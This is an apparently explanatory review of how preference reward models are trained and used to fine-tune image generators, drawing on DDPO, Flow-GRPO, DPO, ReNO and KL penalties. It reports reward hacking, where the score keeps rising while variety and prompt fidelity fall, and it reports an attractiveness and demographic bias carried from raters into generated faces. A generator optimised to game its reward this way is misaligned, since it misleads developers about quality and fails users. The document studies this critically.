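Most of these models beat the people at predicting preferences, which Kirstain and colleagues call "superhuman" performance. They add that their human guessers didn't know what the user had in mind. Wu and colleagues also mention a statistical reason for HPS v2, which is that a model trained on many annotators learns their average preference. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer portrait A. A model that always picks A will agree with a randomly chosen person 70 per cent of the time. Another randomly chosen person will agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because that person sometimes prefers B. The model can therefore score higher than a person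 without being a better judge of pictures.

The accuracy figures also depend heavily on the test. Ma and colleagues report that PickScore gets 79.8 per cent on HPD v2 but 65.6 per cent on HPD v3. HPSv3 gets 76.9 per cent on HPD v3 and 66.8 per cent on the ImageReward test.

HPSv3 also changed how training treats doubtful votes. Earlier models gave each image one exact score. HPSv3 estimates a bell curve for each image, with a mean and a spread, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible scores for both images. If two images have means 2 points apart and no spread, the formula gives the higher-scoring image an 88 per cent chance of winning. If each curve has a standard deviation of 3, this falls to about 67 per cent. The training loss for a vote for the lower-scoring image then falls from about 2.1 to 1.1, so a careless or unusual vote changes the scores less.

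With the same starting model, the new loss raised accuracy only slightly, from 76.3 to 76.9 per cent on HPD v3 and from 70.6 to 72.8 per cent on Pick-a-Pic. One likely reason is that Ma and colleagues had already discarded the annotated pairs on which people disagreed most. The spread also can't distinguish a careless vote from a real difference in taste, since both make the outcome harder to predict. Developers who rank images only by their mean scores don't use the spread at all.

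### Reward models in 2026

Single-score reward models remain in use, and Ban and colleagues tested how much they benefit from more votes. They retrained the generator with versions of their Arena reward model that had learned from different numbers of votes, and an AI judge compared the results with the original generator's images. More votes helped, but most of the gain came from the first 100,000. The retrained generator won 53.7 per cent of comparisons when the reward model had learned from about 10,000 votes, 60.7 per cent with 100,000, 61.1 per cent with 500,000, and 64.2 per cent with the full set of over 5 million.

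Other developers have reward models write out reasons before they judge. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes one with 8 billion weights that predicts preferences better than all the open single-score models it was compared with. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports that its 9-billion-weight model beat every open model tested on the text-to-image part of the MMRB2 benchmark. *RubricRM* (2026) instead compares two images using a list of criteria that changes with the case.

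*Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which introduced that benchmark, found AI judges less accurate than people. Its four tasks include making and editing images, and each has 1,000 pairs on which human experts strongly agreed. People score over 90 per cent, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general models used as AI judges, reach 66 to 75 per cent. The human score is high partly because the pairs were chosen for expert agreement. The earlier "superhuman" results show that reward models can match or beat one person where tastes vary, but even strong AI judges made many errors on pairs that experts found clear.

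Reward models also differ in how they score the same images. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) tested software that predicts, before an image exists, which option HPS v2 will score highly. On 100 prompts, ImageReward scored the ordinary image above the one the software selected more than half the time. A developer's choice of reward model therefore also determines which summary of people's preferences is used.

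### What a single score discards

The gap of 0.20 between the two portraits could come from 100 raters who hardly care and choose A slightly more often than B, or from 55 who love A and 45 who can't stand it. Bradley-Terry gives both groups the same gap because it uses only the share of votes. PickScore's training also treats indifference like disagreement, since two ties have the same effect as one vote for each image.

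The scores also omit how strongly raters feel, for the same reason. If 90 raters out of 100 choose A for a trivial improvement in contrast, the gap in A's favor is 2.20. If 55 choose A because the other portrait insults them, the gap is 0.20. The gap reflects how consistently people choose an image, so a developer who reads it as how much they care will sometimes be badly wrong.

The loss also doesn't distinguish between raters, so someone who makes 1,000 judgments can have as much influence on the score as 100 people who make ten each. Kirstain and colleagues gave less weight to prompts with many judgments, which limits the influence of a user who judges one prompt repeatedly but does little about a user who writes hundreds of prompts. When groups of raters disagree, the fitted score leans towards the group that supplied more votes, which matters most for judgments of harm. Ranking by the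 score then hides how close a vote was, since portrait A comes first every time rather than 55 times in 100.

A single score also hides the rater's reasons. A 3 may reflect a well-drawn hand, pleasant light or a feature that happened to appear with them. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) argues that this makes single scores hard to interpret and easy to exploit, and replaces them with weighted, written rules, so a developer can see which rules raise an image's score. *DyCoRM* (2026) lets the user choose the criteria. In its test, each reward model picked one image per prompt from the output of eight generators, and five expert annotators ranked the picks. They preferred DyCoRM's picks to those of HPSv3, PickScore and ImageReward, with a clearer lead when the task named specific criteria. Both methods recover some of the reasons behind a choice, but separating the criteria doesn't capture differences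 between raters, who can agree that light matters and still prefer different light.

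## How does that score change what the generator produces?

A reward model scores images but doesn't change the generator that makes them. Suppose the generator makes warmly lit and plainly lit portraits of a baker equally often, and the reward model scores the warm ones 0.20 higher, the gap that a vote of 55 to 45 produces. To get more warm portraits, a developer has to use that gap to change the generator's weights or the noise it starts from.

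### Training on the best images

The most direct way to use the score is to train the generator on its better pictures. The generator makes a batch of portraits, raters or a reward model score them, the developer keeps the top few, and the generator trains on those as it once trained on captioned photographs. In a variant called reward-weighted regression, the developer keeps every portrait, but high-scoring ones count for more in the training error. Lee and colleagues' early experiment with Stable Diffusion used a method of this kind.

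The generator learns little or nothing from rejected images this way. A portrait with six fingers is dropped from the batch, but nothing in the training discourages the generator from making another. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of training with their own reinforcement-learning method and report that theirs performed much better.

### Following the score's gradient

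A reward model is a neural network, so software can compute its gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel would raise or lower the score. The software can then trace the effect back from the pixels to the generator's weights and adjust the weights to raise the score.

Generating a picture takes dozens of denoising steps, and tracing the gradient through all of them uses a great deal of memory. *ImageReward* introduced a shortcut called reward feedback learning (ReFL). The generator denoises as usual up to a randomly chosen late step, then predicts the finished picture directly. The reward model scores the prediction, and the gradient passes back through that one step. The step has to be late because good and bad pictures became distinguishable only after about 30 of 40 steps. DRaFT and AlignProp, also from 2023, instead pass the gradient through the full sampling procedure, according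 to *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

These methods learn quickly because a gradient carries far more information than a single number. They also push the generator directly toward whatever raises the score, including features that raters never considered. They need a score that has a gradient, so a person's click can't serve as one.

ReNO uses the same gradient but stops at the starting noise and leaves the weights alone. Abdel Magid and colleagues give its update rule, which in slightly simplified notation is:

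ε_new = ε + η ∇[ K(ε) + λ s(G(ε, c), c) ]

Here ε is the starting noise, c is the prompt, G(ε, c) is the picture the generator makes from them, and s is its score. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the noise, η sets the size of each change, and λ sets how much the score counts. K is a regularisation term that keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise. The software repeats the update until this one portrait scores well. The next user starts from fresh noise and an unchanged generator, so no changes carry over, but every picture requires many runs. The updates can change the picture greatly, including who appears in it, and one known failure is a high-scoring image that ignores the prompt.

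### Reinforcement learning over the denoising steps

DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues, treats denoising as a series of steps with a single score at the end. Each step is partly random, so the software can compute how likely the generator was to produce that step's result. Training raises the probability of the steps that led to high-scoring pictures. It needs only the score, not access to the reward model's internals, so the score can be a file size as well as a prediction of human taste. DPOK, from the same year, adds a penalty for moving away from the base model.

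Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, normally follow a fixed path once they have their starting noise, which leaves no random moves to reinforce. Flow-GRPO solves this by adding noise at every step and correcting the direction of travel, so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same. A round of training then goes as follows. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and the reward model scores each finished picture. The software then converts the scores into advantages:

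advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

For example, a group might contain two warm portraits and two plain ones, with the warm ones scoring 0.20 higher. Each warm portrait gets an advantage of +1 and each plain one gets −1. Training makes the denoising steps that produced the warm portraits more probable and those that produced the plain ones less probable, with a cap on how much any step's probability can change in one round. The generator then makes a new group, and the process repeats.

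If the warm portraits had scored 2.0 higher, the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size, so in this group a taste shared by 55 per cent of raters has as much effect as one shared by 88 per cent. The Flow-GRPO paper gives this formula, but *CANDOR* (2026) points out that the published code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, which gives more weight to prompts with wide gaps. In both versions, a picture's score matters only relative to the scores of other pictures made for the same prompt.

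Liu and colleagues also found that the images generated during training can be rough. Using 10 denoising steps for these images instead of 40 made training more than four times faster, without reducing the final reward.

Most successors try to reduce the method's compute or make its training more stable. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects their reported results on GenEval, an automatic test that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 in 5,600 training steps, and TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.97 in 3,800. AWM matched Flow-GRPO while running 8 to 24 times faster. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) instead changes the reward, basing it on pairwise preferences between pictures.

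### How a slight taste becomes a near-uniform output

A generator that trains only for score does best by always producing the highest-scoring picture. To prevent this, developers often subtract a penalty for distance from the base model. The usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

J = E[ s(x, c) ] − β KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

E[ s(x, c) ] is the average score of the pictures x that the trained generator makes for prompt c. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of ln(p_new/p_old) over the new generator's pictures, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. β sets how strongly training penalizes this change.

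Combining the two terms shows where the best solution lies:

J = −β E[ ln( p_new(x | c) / ( p_old(x | c) e^(s(x, c)/β) ) ) ]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times another KL divergence, between the new probabilities and the old ones multiplied by e^(s/β). J is therefore largest when the two match:

p_new(x | c) = p_old(x | c) e^(s(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Each picture's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β).

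For the baker, warm and plain portraits start out equally common, so after training the odds of a warm one are e^(0.20/β) to 1. At β = 1 the odds are 1.22 to 1, and 55 per cent of portraits are warm, which matches the raters' split. At β = 0.1 the odds are 7.4 to 1, or about 88 per cent, and at β = 0.05 they are 55 to 1, or about 98 per cent. The raters' judgments and the reward model are the same in all three cases. If only 20 per cent of the base model's portraits had been warm, the shares would be 23, 65 and 93 per cent, so a rare feature can still become dominant, but it needs a lower β.

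This happens because the formula uses the vote share as a score, and the odds rise exponentially with that score. As with predicting raters' choices, always siding with the majority gives the best average result. All-warm portraits suit a random rater 55 per cent of the time, while a 55-to-45 mix does so only 50.5 per cent of the time. For that small gain in average approval, the other 45 per cent of raters almost never get the kind of portrait they prefer.

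Real portraits differ in many features at once, which makes the effect stronger. Suppose a smile and a blurred background each add another 0.20 to the score, and all three features occur independently in half of the base model's portraits. Only one in eight of those portraits has all three. The share rises to 68 per cent at β = 0.1 and about 95 per cent at β = 0.05, so three mild preferences are enough to give most portraits the same combination of features.

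### Learning from pairs without a reward model

The same formula lets a developer skip the reward model. Rearranged, it gives a picture's score as β ln(p_new/p_old) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract the score of one baker portrait from another's. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives direct preference optimisation, or DPO. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) sets out the loss for text models, and with W for the chosen picture and L for the rejected one it reads:

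Loss = −E[ ln σ( β ln( p_new(W | c) / p_old(W | c) ) − β ln( p_new(L | c) / p_old(L | c) ) ) ]

Training lowers this loss by increasing the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with the base model. *Anomaly-Preference Image Generation* (2026) motivates this approach by noting that training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning takes more computation and can be unstable.

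Diffusion-DPO, published by Wallace and colleagues in 2024, adapted direct preference optimization (DPO) to images that people had ranked. An image generator can't easily compute the probability of a finished picture, so Diffusion-DPO instead uses the generator's error in removing noise from it. Training adds noise to both images in a pair and adjusts the generator so that its error, compared with the base model's, improves more on the image people preferred than on the other.

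DPO does not use a separate reward model, but it still amplifies raters' preferences. If raters split 55 to 45 over warm and plain portraits, the ideal DPO solution is the same exponential formula, with the same β. However, the pairs are usually fixed before training starts, so if the generator drifts towards a kind of picture that no rater saw, there are no new ratings to correct it.

### What the formula leaves out

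The formula describes the end point of perfect training, but developers stop earlier. The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, not just on β. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and reward models use different scales, so a β of 0.05 may be a weak penalty with one reward model and a strong penalty with another.

The formula also preserves variety that real training can lose. If two warm portraits have the same score, their relative probabilities don't change, so a generator that showed both old and young bakers in warm light would continue to show both. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, explain that real training can reduce this variety because the network responds smoothly to its starting noise. Making one successful picture more probable also makes nearby starting points produce pictures more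 like it. In the limit, every starting noise leads to one of the group's few best pictures.

The penalty also differs in that, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* notes, it acts only on pictures the generator still makes. Once plain portraits stop appearing in the training groups, nothing in those groups shows that they are missing.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas the generator uses one set of weights for all prompts. Zhang and Liu compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO training on 553 GenEval prompts outside its training set, using 32 starting noises per prompt. On four of the six skills, such as counting, the base model already solved nearly every prompt at least once in 32 attempts. Training mostly made those successes more frequent, so one picture from the trained generator matched the best of 4 to 10 from the base model. Picking the best of eight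 base-model pictures would have recovered 90 per cent of the gain on the five skills other than spatial relations.

Spatial relations behaved differently. The base model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 spatial prompts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", yet the trained generator got those right 93 per cent of the time. The base model might still have had a small chance of success on them, so this alone doesn't rule out amplification. But the trained generator did about as well on these prompts as on those the base model had sometimes solved. Zhang and Liu conclude that learning from successes on some prompts fixed a fault that affected many. Their reward came from an object detector, not from raters. But if raters favoured warm light in pictures of bakers, the generator could plausibly learn to use it in pictures of lighthouses in the same way.

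### Gains that people notice

The best evidence that this training pleases people comes from voters who had no part in building the reward model. Alibaba trained its Qwen-Image-2.0 generator against several reward models and entered the versions from before and after this training in public arenas (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*). The generator's Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193 for making images from text and from 1256 to 1349 for editing. At those ratings, the trained version should win about 61 per cent of votes against its predecessor for text-to-image and 63 per cent for editing. The text-to-image rating rose in all eight sub-categories, most in 3D modelling and photorealism.

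These are solid gains, similar to the 69 points that Ban and colleagues obtained by training on Arena votes, but the older version still wins nearly four votes in ten. An arena voter also sees only one pair of pictures at a time, so a generator can rise in the ranking while its portraits of bakers become more alike.

### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

Over-optimisation, which developers often call reward hacking, means training a generator to raise its score beyond the point where people find the images better. The images often become less varied too, although each may still look good by itself.

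In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both on the generator FLUX.1-dev. They trained it to score higher on HPS v2.1, a version of HPS v2, separately using Flow-GRPO, the related method DanceGRPO, and their own method, D²-Align. They then gave each version 3,200 prompts that asked for different faces, art styles, layouts or tones.

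| Version | HPS v2.1 score | GenEval | Similarity between faces (lower is more varied) | Range of art styles | Variety of layout | Variety of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before training | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

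Flow-GRPO produced the highest score on the reward model and the least variety on every measure. Its range of art styles shrank by three-quarters. The prompts already specified styles and tones, so a user could not have restored the variety by asking for it. Some portraits came out nearly identical even though the prompts described different people, and requests for black and white produced the usual look. The generator also became worse at drawing what the prompt described, as the fall in its GenEval score shows.

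When 20 evaluators judged which version best delivered the requested variety of tone, they chose the untrained FLUX 26.7 per cent of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3 per cent and Flow-GRPO 7.7 per cent. In a separate study of overall preference on 100 ordinary prompts, D²-Align won 48.2 per cent of choices among five versions, although DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO both had higher HPS scores. Chen and colleagues were testing their own method against rivals, and they took Flow-GRPO's settings from a setup meant for PickScore, so better tuning might have improved its results.

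*Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports the same pattern with PickScore and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training with GRPO, the method underlying Flow-GRPO, lowered a standard measure of the differences between pictures from 0.65 to 0.38. It also lowered the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct pictures in a set, from 73 to 36. Older methods do no better; on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO cut the first measure from 0.75 to 0.40.

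### How well the safeguards work

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, and it protects picture quality fairly well. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to do well on GenEval with and without the penalty, and both versions scored 0.95. An automatic quality score called DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. Training took longer with the penalty, and the researchers say reward hacking still occurred on certain prompts.

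The evidence on variety is less encouraging. With PickScore as the reward, Liu and colleagues found that training without the penalty made different starting noises produce nearly identical pictures. They report that the penalty prevented this, but they relied on example pictures. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* measured variety and found that training lowered it from 0.65 to 0.38 without the penalty and to 0.40 with it, so the penalty preserved only about a tenth of the variety otherwise lost. A stronger penalty would presumably preserve more variety but result in a lower score. Both results are consistent with the penalty slowing the collapse, but the measured one makes it hard to call the problem solved.

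The penalty also preserves the base model's mistakes. Zhang and Liu give the example of "a purple bear", which the base model draws as a toy. The version trained with the penalty still drew a toy, while the version trained without it drew the animal, though always in one pale style.

Developers can also combine several reward models, hoping that a picture that exploits one will score badly on another. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP's score to HPS v2.1, Flow-GRPO's score for variety of art styles rose from 0.044 to 0.133, and its GenEval score rose from 0.517 to 0.636. But its variety of style, layout and tone stayed below the untrained generator's. The researchers also warn that results depend heavily on how developers weight the reward models.

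Stopping training early takes even less computation, but developers need to know when to stop. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) uses scorers that played no part in training to check for problems, and shows pictures from DDPO and DRaFT at the last saved point before significant collapse. A developer who watched only the training score would not recognise that point, because the score may keep rising. Stopping early also does not replace the penalty, since Liu and colleagues found that a well-chosen penalty let the generator reach the same high reward with better pictures.

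Newer methods aim to increase variety directly. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* adds a bonus for pictures that differ from the rest of their group, slightly randomises the prompt's internal representation and excludes outlying pictures from each update. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this gave a variety score of 0.47, compared with 0.40 for the penalty, and a higher PickScore reward. D²-Align learns a correction to the reward model before it trains the generator. It kept or increased the variety of the original FLUX, which is the best result here, but Chen and colleagues measured this on a benchmark they designed themselves.

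### What developers disclose

Technical reports now describe this stage in some detail. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), on an open generator from the Chinese company Tencent, lists five training steps. Tencent first fine-tuned the generator on selected human-annotated examples, then used DPO to reduce distorted shapes and other visible faults. Next it used MixGRPO, a relative of Flow-GRPO that adds randomness to only some of the denoising steps, with Tencent's own unpublished reward models for style, composition and lighting. It then used SRPO, which passes a score's gradient back through a single denoising step, and an in-house method called ReDA to improve realism and clarity. A single product can therefore combine three of the approaches above, and outsiders cannot tell which of them caused a given tendency in its pictures.

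Tencent also had more than 100 professional evaluators compare the finished generator with others on 1,000 prompts. It beat its predecessor, HunyuanImage 2.1, by 14.1 percentage points. The two generators differ in much more than this stage, so the comparison doesn't show how much human feedback contributed.

The Qwen-Image-2.0-RL report goes further by comparing the same generator before and after this training. Xu and colleagues had people score images from 1 to 5 and trained separate reward models for match to the prompt, aesthetics and portraits (including facial attractiveness). They trained one copy of the generator to make images and another to edit them, then taught a single generator to imitate both.

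The team tried both scores and pairwise choices and chose scores, reporting that the reward model trained on them led to better textures and fewer faults. They attribute this to scores recording how good a picture is, not just which one is better. Their evidence consists of example pictures, and the two groups of raters also followed different instructions, so the format may not be the whole explanation. Scores could in principle keep a slight preference from having a large effect on training. But the training divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group, so if 24 portraits differ by only a few hundredths of a point in aesthetics, the division stretches those differences to the same range as large ones. The team drops prompts whose pictures all get similar combined scores, which only limits the problem, since pictures that differ widely in one quality may hardly differ in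 another.

The report also describes failures. When the team trained on all 40 denoising steps, reward hacking degraded the pictures within a few iterations. Training on a subset, mostly the early, noisy steps that settle the layout, slowed this down. In another trial, the team switched off guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture. The reward scores rose steadily, but the generator lost the ability to reproduce particular styles and the faces of well-known celebrities.

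Neither report's main text says how many people supplied the ratings used in training, who they were or how often they disagreed. Neither gives a value for β, which sets the strength of the penalty. Without that value and the split among raters, an outsider can't tell whether a look that dominates these generators' pictures began as a strong preference or as a narrow majority, such as 55 to 45.

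## Do raters' ideas of beauty reach the trained model?

People tend to credit good-looking strangers with other good qualities, such as kindness or intelligence, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. If it extends to pictures, raters will judge a portrait of a handsome baker to be better made than an equally good portrait of a plain one, and training can turn raters' mild preference into a generator's usual output. In October 2026, Mannering and colleagues traced this bias through each step, from people ranking faces to a simulated leaderboard, reward models and generators. They tested each step in a separate experiment, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

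### How people ranked the faces

The researchers recruited 51 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and kept 47 after excluding incomplete surveys and people who withdrew consent. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The researchers asked some participants to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Two faces in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the other two came from a generator trained on that collection, but the researchers described all four as AI-generated. Participants also rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

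The main test uses only the photographs, so flaws in the generated faces can't affect the result. For each set, the researchers subtracted a participant's attractiveness rating for the lower-ranked photograph from the rating for the higher-ranked one, then averaged these differences for each participant. The averages tended to be positive, whereas they would scatter around zero if looks had no bearing on rank. This tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction than under the fidelity one. Chance alone would produce a result this strong less than once in 1,000 tries under the aesthetic instruction and about twice in 1,000 under the fidelity one.

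Familiar faces did not rank significantly higher, so there was no clear sign that participants rewarded celebrities they recognised. Faces they found trustworthy did rank significantly higher, though the evidence for this was weaker.

Forty-seven people are enough to detect a shared tendency, but too few to measure its size with any precision or to compare groups of raters. A bigger problem is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so someone who had just put a face first may have given it a higher rating to match. Ratings from a separate group of people would have avoided this.

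The test also assumes that the two photographs in a set are equally good pictures. None of the photographs in the study has the dataset's "blurry" label. The researchers also ran an AI-image detector, which on average rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake than the photographs in 87 of the 100 sets. But this doesn't show that the photographs are equally good, because it compares them with generated faces and not with each other, as the main test does. A celebrity in a studio portrait has flattering light, make-up and perhaps some retouching, while a celebrity photographed leaving a restaurant has none of these. The studio portrait is then the better photograph and also shows the more attractive face, so a rater who puts it first may be judging the photography.

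So people gave higher ranks to faces they found attractive, but it's less certain that looks were the reason. An experiment by Makowski and colleagues, cited by Mannering and colleagues, makes that explanation more plausible. Participants saw pairs of real faces and had to say which were AI-generated, and they were more likely to judge the attractive ones real. A rater who makes that association could favour an attractive face while sincerely trying to judge fidelity.

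### The simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. They took the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face from each set, and treated the photographs and the generated faces as two competing teams. They replayed the participants' choices as matches in random order 10,000 times, starting both teams at an Elo rating of 1500. On average, the generated faces finished at 1562 and the photographs at 1438, a 124-point lead that corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of votes.

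The two teams had average attractiveness ratings of 68 and 34. When the researchers reversed the selection, the photographs were 9.8 points more attractive and led by only 12 Elo points.

A rough calculation separates the effect of attractiveness from other differences between the teams. Suppose each point of attractiveness adds *a* Elo points, and generated faces have a fixed advantage of *b* Elo points. Then 33.8*a* + *b* = 124 and 9.8*a* − *b* = 12, so *a* is about 3.1 and *b* is about 19. On this estimate, attractiveness accounts for about 105 of the 124 points. Because *b* is positive, the generated faces would still have a slight lead if both groups were equally attractive. That makes it hard to accept the researchers' assumption that the photographs were the better pictures, at least in raters' eyes. If raters saw no loss of quality in the generated faces, attractiveness did not have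 to make up for one.

The researchers say the simulation shows a possible weakness and doesn't measure distortion on any existing leaderboard. Arena's voters judge pictures of all kinds, and no developer enters a set of faces chosen for their looks. If the estimate of 3.1 holds, a generator whose faces are 10 points more attractive than a rival's would gain about 31 Elo points on prompts for faces and less overall, an advantage that a developer competing for a top place might well want.

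### How reward models score attractive faces

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity portraits and used an editing model to change one attribute at a time, such as hair colour, age or attractiveness. They edited 40 attributes in each portrait, at four random strengths per attribute, which produced 16,000 faces. They scored every face with the caption "a photo of a face" and measured the correlation between the strength of each edit and the score. MPS, in the table, is the reward model Zhang and colleagues trained on their multi-quality scores.

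| Scorer | Correlation with the "attractive" edit | Strongest correlation of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive, level with pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION predictor | Outside the top five, so no stronger than 0.31 | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | Outside the top five, so no stronger than 0.27 | Heavy make-up (−0.33) |

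The last two rows are the controls, which the researchers describe as reward models not trained on human preferences. This is true of CLIP. Adding lipstick lowered CLIP's score (−0.31) but raised PickScore's (0.51), even though PickScore started from a version of CLIP. Raters' choices are the obvious explanation for the difference.

The LAION predictor is a poor control because it learned from people's ratings. Mannering and colleagues see no pattern in the attributes that affect its score most, but blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows raised the score and a moustache lowered it, which looks like a bias towards women. The predictor's results do suggest that training on human ratings doesn't always make attractiveness the strongest influence. Attractiveness isn't the strongest influence on ImageReward either, possibly because its raters' instructions put fidelity first.

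The editing is another weak point because the researchers can't guarantee that it changed only attractiveness. Making a face "more attractive" may also smooth the skin, change the apparent age or improve the picture. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for audits of this kind. It examines four scorers, including PickScore and HPS v2, and argues that they reward picture fidelity rather than a human trait. If the same is true here, some edits would lower the score because they damage the image.

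Mannering and colleagues therefore repeated the test on unedited photographs, using HPSv3 because its training data included real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels in two datasets, one of celebrities and one with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. They also ran a regression that drops the weakest predictors first as a penalty increases. Attractiveness was the last of the 40 attributes to drop out, at a penalty of 0.63, while the next to last, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. Edits can't explain these results, but better photography could.

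Across 50,000 faces that five generators made for varied prompts, the correlation between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 for the four most affected reward models. A correlation of 0.35 means that attractiveness accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores. The correlations were lowest for faces from a version of FLUX.2, at 0.07 to 0.19. Attractiveness therefore has a minor influence on the score of an ordinary picture from a recent generator, though training can amplify that influence.

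In one example, a face's attractiveness outweighed image quality in reward models' scores. The researchers generated an attractive face with Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, blurred it, and had OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, from 2026, restore it as an unattractive face. The Stable Diffusion picture has misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, while the GPT-Image-2 picture has no obvious faults. Four reward models, including ImageReward, still scored the Stable Diffusion picture higher. This is only one pair, and the researchers chose it to illustrate the point.

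### From scores to generated faces

To test whether the bias reaches generators, Mannering and colleagues used AlignProp to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1's scores. They also used DRaFT and PickScore's scores to fine-tune a model that makes only celebrity-style faces. After each of three rounds of training, they generated 5,000 images and used a separate model, trained on people's ratings of real photographs, to estimate how attractive the faces were on a scale from 0 to 1. This model's estimates matched the yes-or-no attractiveness labels in a celebrity dataset 81 per cent of the time.

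Average attractiveness rose during training in both generators. The faces also became noticeably younger and more female, and the face-only generator often turned non-white faces white. "Attractive" here therefore partly means having these other traits, which reflects the judgments of the people who labelled the photographs as well as those who chose between generated images.

The experiment did not include a comparison run trained on a score that isn't based on raters' judgments, such as CLIP's. Fine-tuning also removed visible faults, and a face with properly drawn eyes probably looks more attractive for that reason alone, so some of the rise may come from better drawing.

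The experiment with "a photo of an unattractive face" is more telling because the prompt describes the opposite of what raters favour. The researchers used ReNO, which adjusts an image's starting noise to raise its score, for 20 steps on 5,000 images from each of three generators. PixArt-α followed the prompt well at first, with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15, but optimisation raised that average to 0.87. SDXL-Turbo's average rose from 0.49 to 0.69. ReNO used scores from HPSv2.1, which also takes the prompt into account, so a faithful picture should have had an advantage. Yet PixArt-α's average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the faces moved away from the prompt.

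In a smaller test on PixArt-α, the researchers ran 50 steps on 100 images for each of three prompts, asking for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. Nearly all the results were very attractive. Of the 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, according to an automatic classifier. Most of those that changed age group became younger. All 300 were classified as white before and after.

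This is strong evidence about HPSv2.1 but weaker evidence about the products people use. ReNO does not change the generator's weights, and PixArt-α could draw unattractive faces until the optimisation began. The fine-tuned generators are also old. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and the face-only model uses a design from 2020. Current developers combine several rewards and often penalise distance from the base model, and either practice could weaken the effect.

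Developers can also favour attractive faces on purpose. Alibaba had a reward model score Qwen-Image-2.0's portraits for facial attractiveness, so a prettier face in that generator's output may result from this scoring rather than from a halo effect that raters failed to notice.

### Ugly, bleak and abstract pictures

In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model learns an average taste that may belong to no actual user, and that developers then apply it to everyone. Artists sometimes want an ugly picture. The Dadaists used ugliness to confront the horror of the First World War. If a user asks for such a picture and the generator beautifies it, the developer's standard has replaced the user's. Guo and colleagues add that people may then adapt their taste to the pictures they get, which the paper calls "reversed alignment". They compare the reward score to a step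 count or a grade average, where a simple number gradually displaces the richer thing it was supposed to measure.

Their experiments test the part of this argument about prompts. The researchers had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary photo captions to request two to four qualities that raters normally mark down, such as poor lighting or missing detail. Ten generators each made one picture from every original caption and one from every rewritten caption. The researchers then scored both pictures against the rewritten caption and checked whether the one that fitted it better got the higher score. An AI judge decided which picture fitted better, and its choices agreed closely with people's.

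CLIP picked the right picture 91.3 per cent of the time and BLIP 96.5 per cent. Among the reward models, PickScore was right 85.1 per cent of the time, ImageReward 76.2, MPS 70.6, HPSv2.1 56.5 and HPSv3 38.1, which is worse than guessing. The first four started from CLIP or BLIP, so preference training probably caused most of their loss, rather than an inability to understand the captions. The cause is less clear for HPSv3 because the researchers did not test the model it started from.

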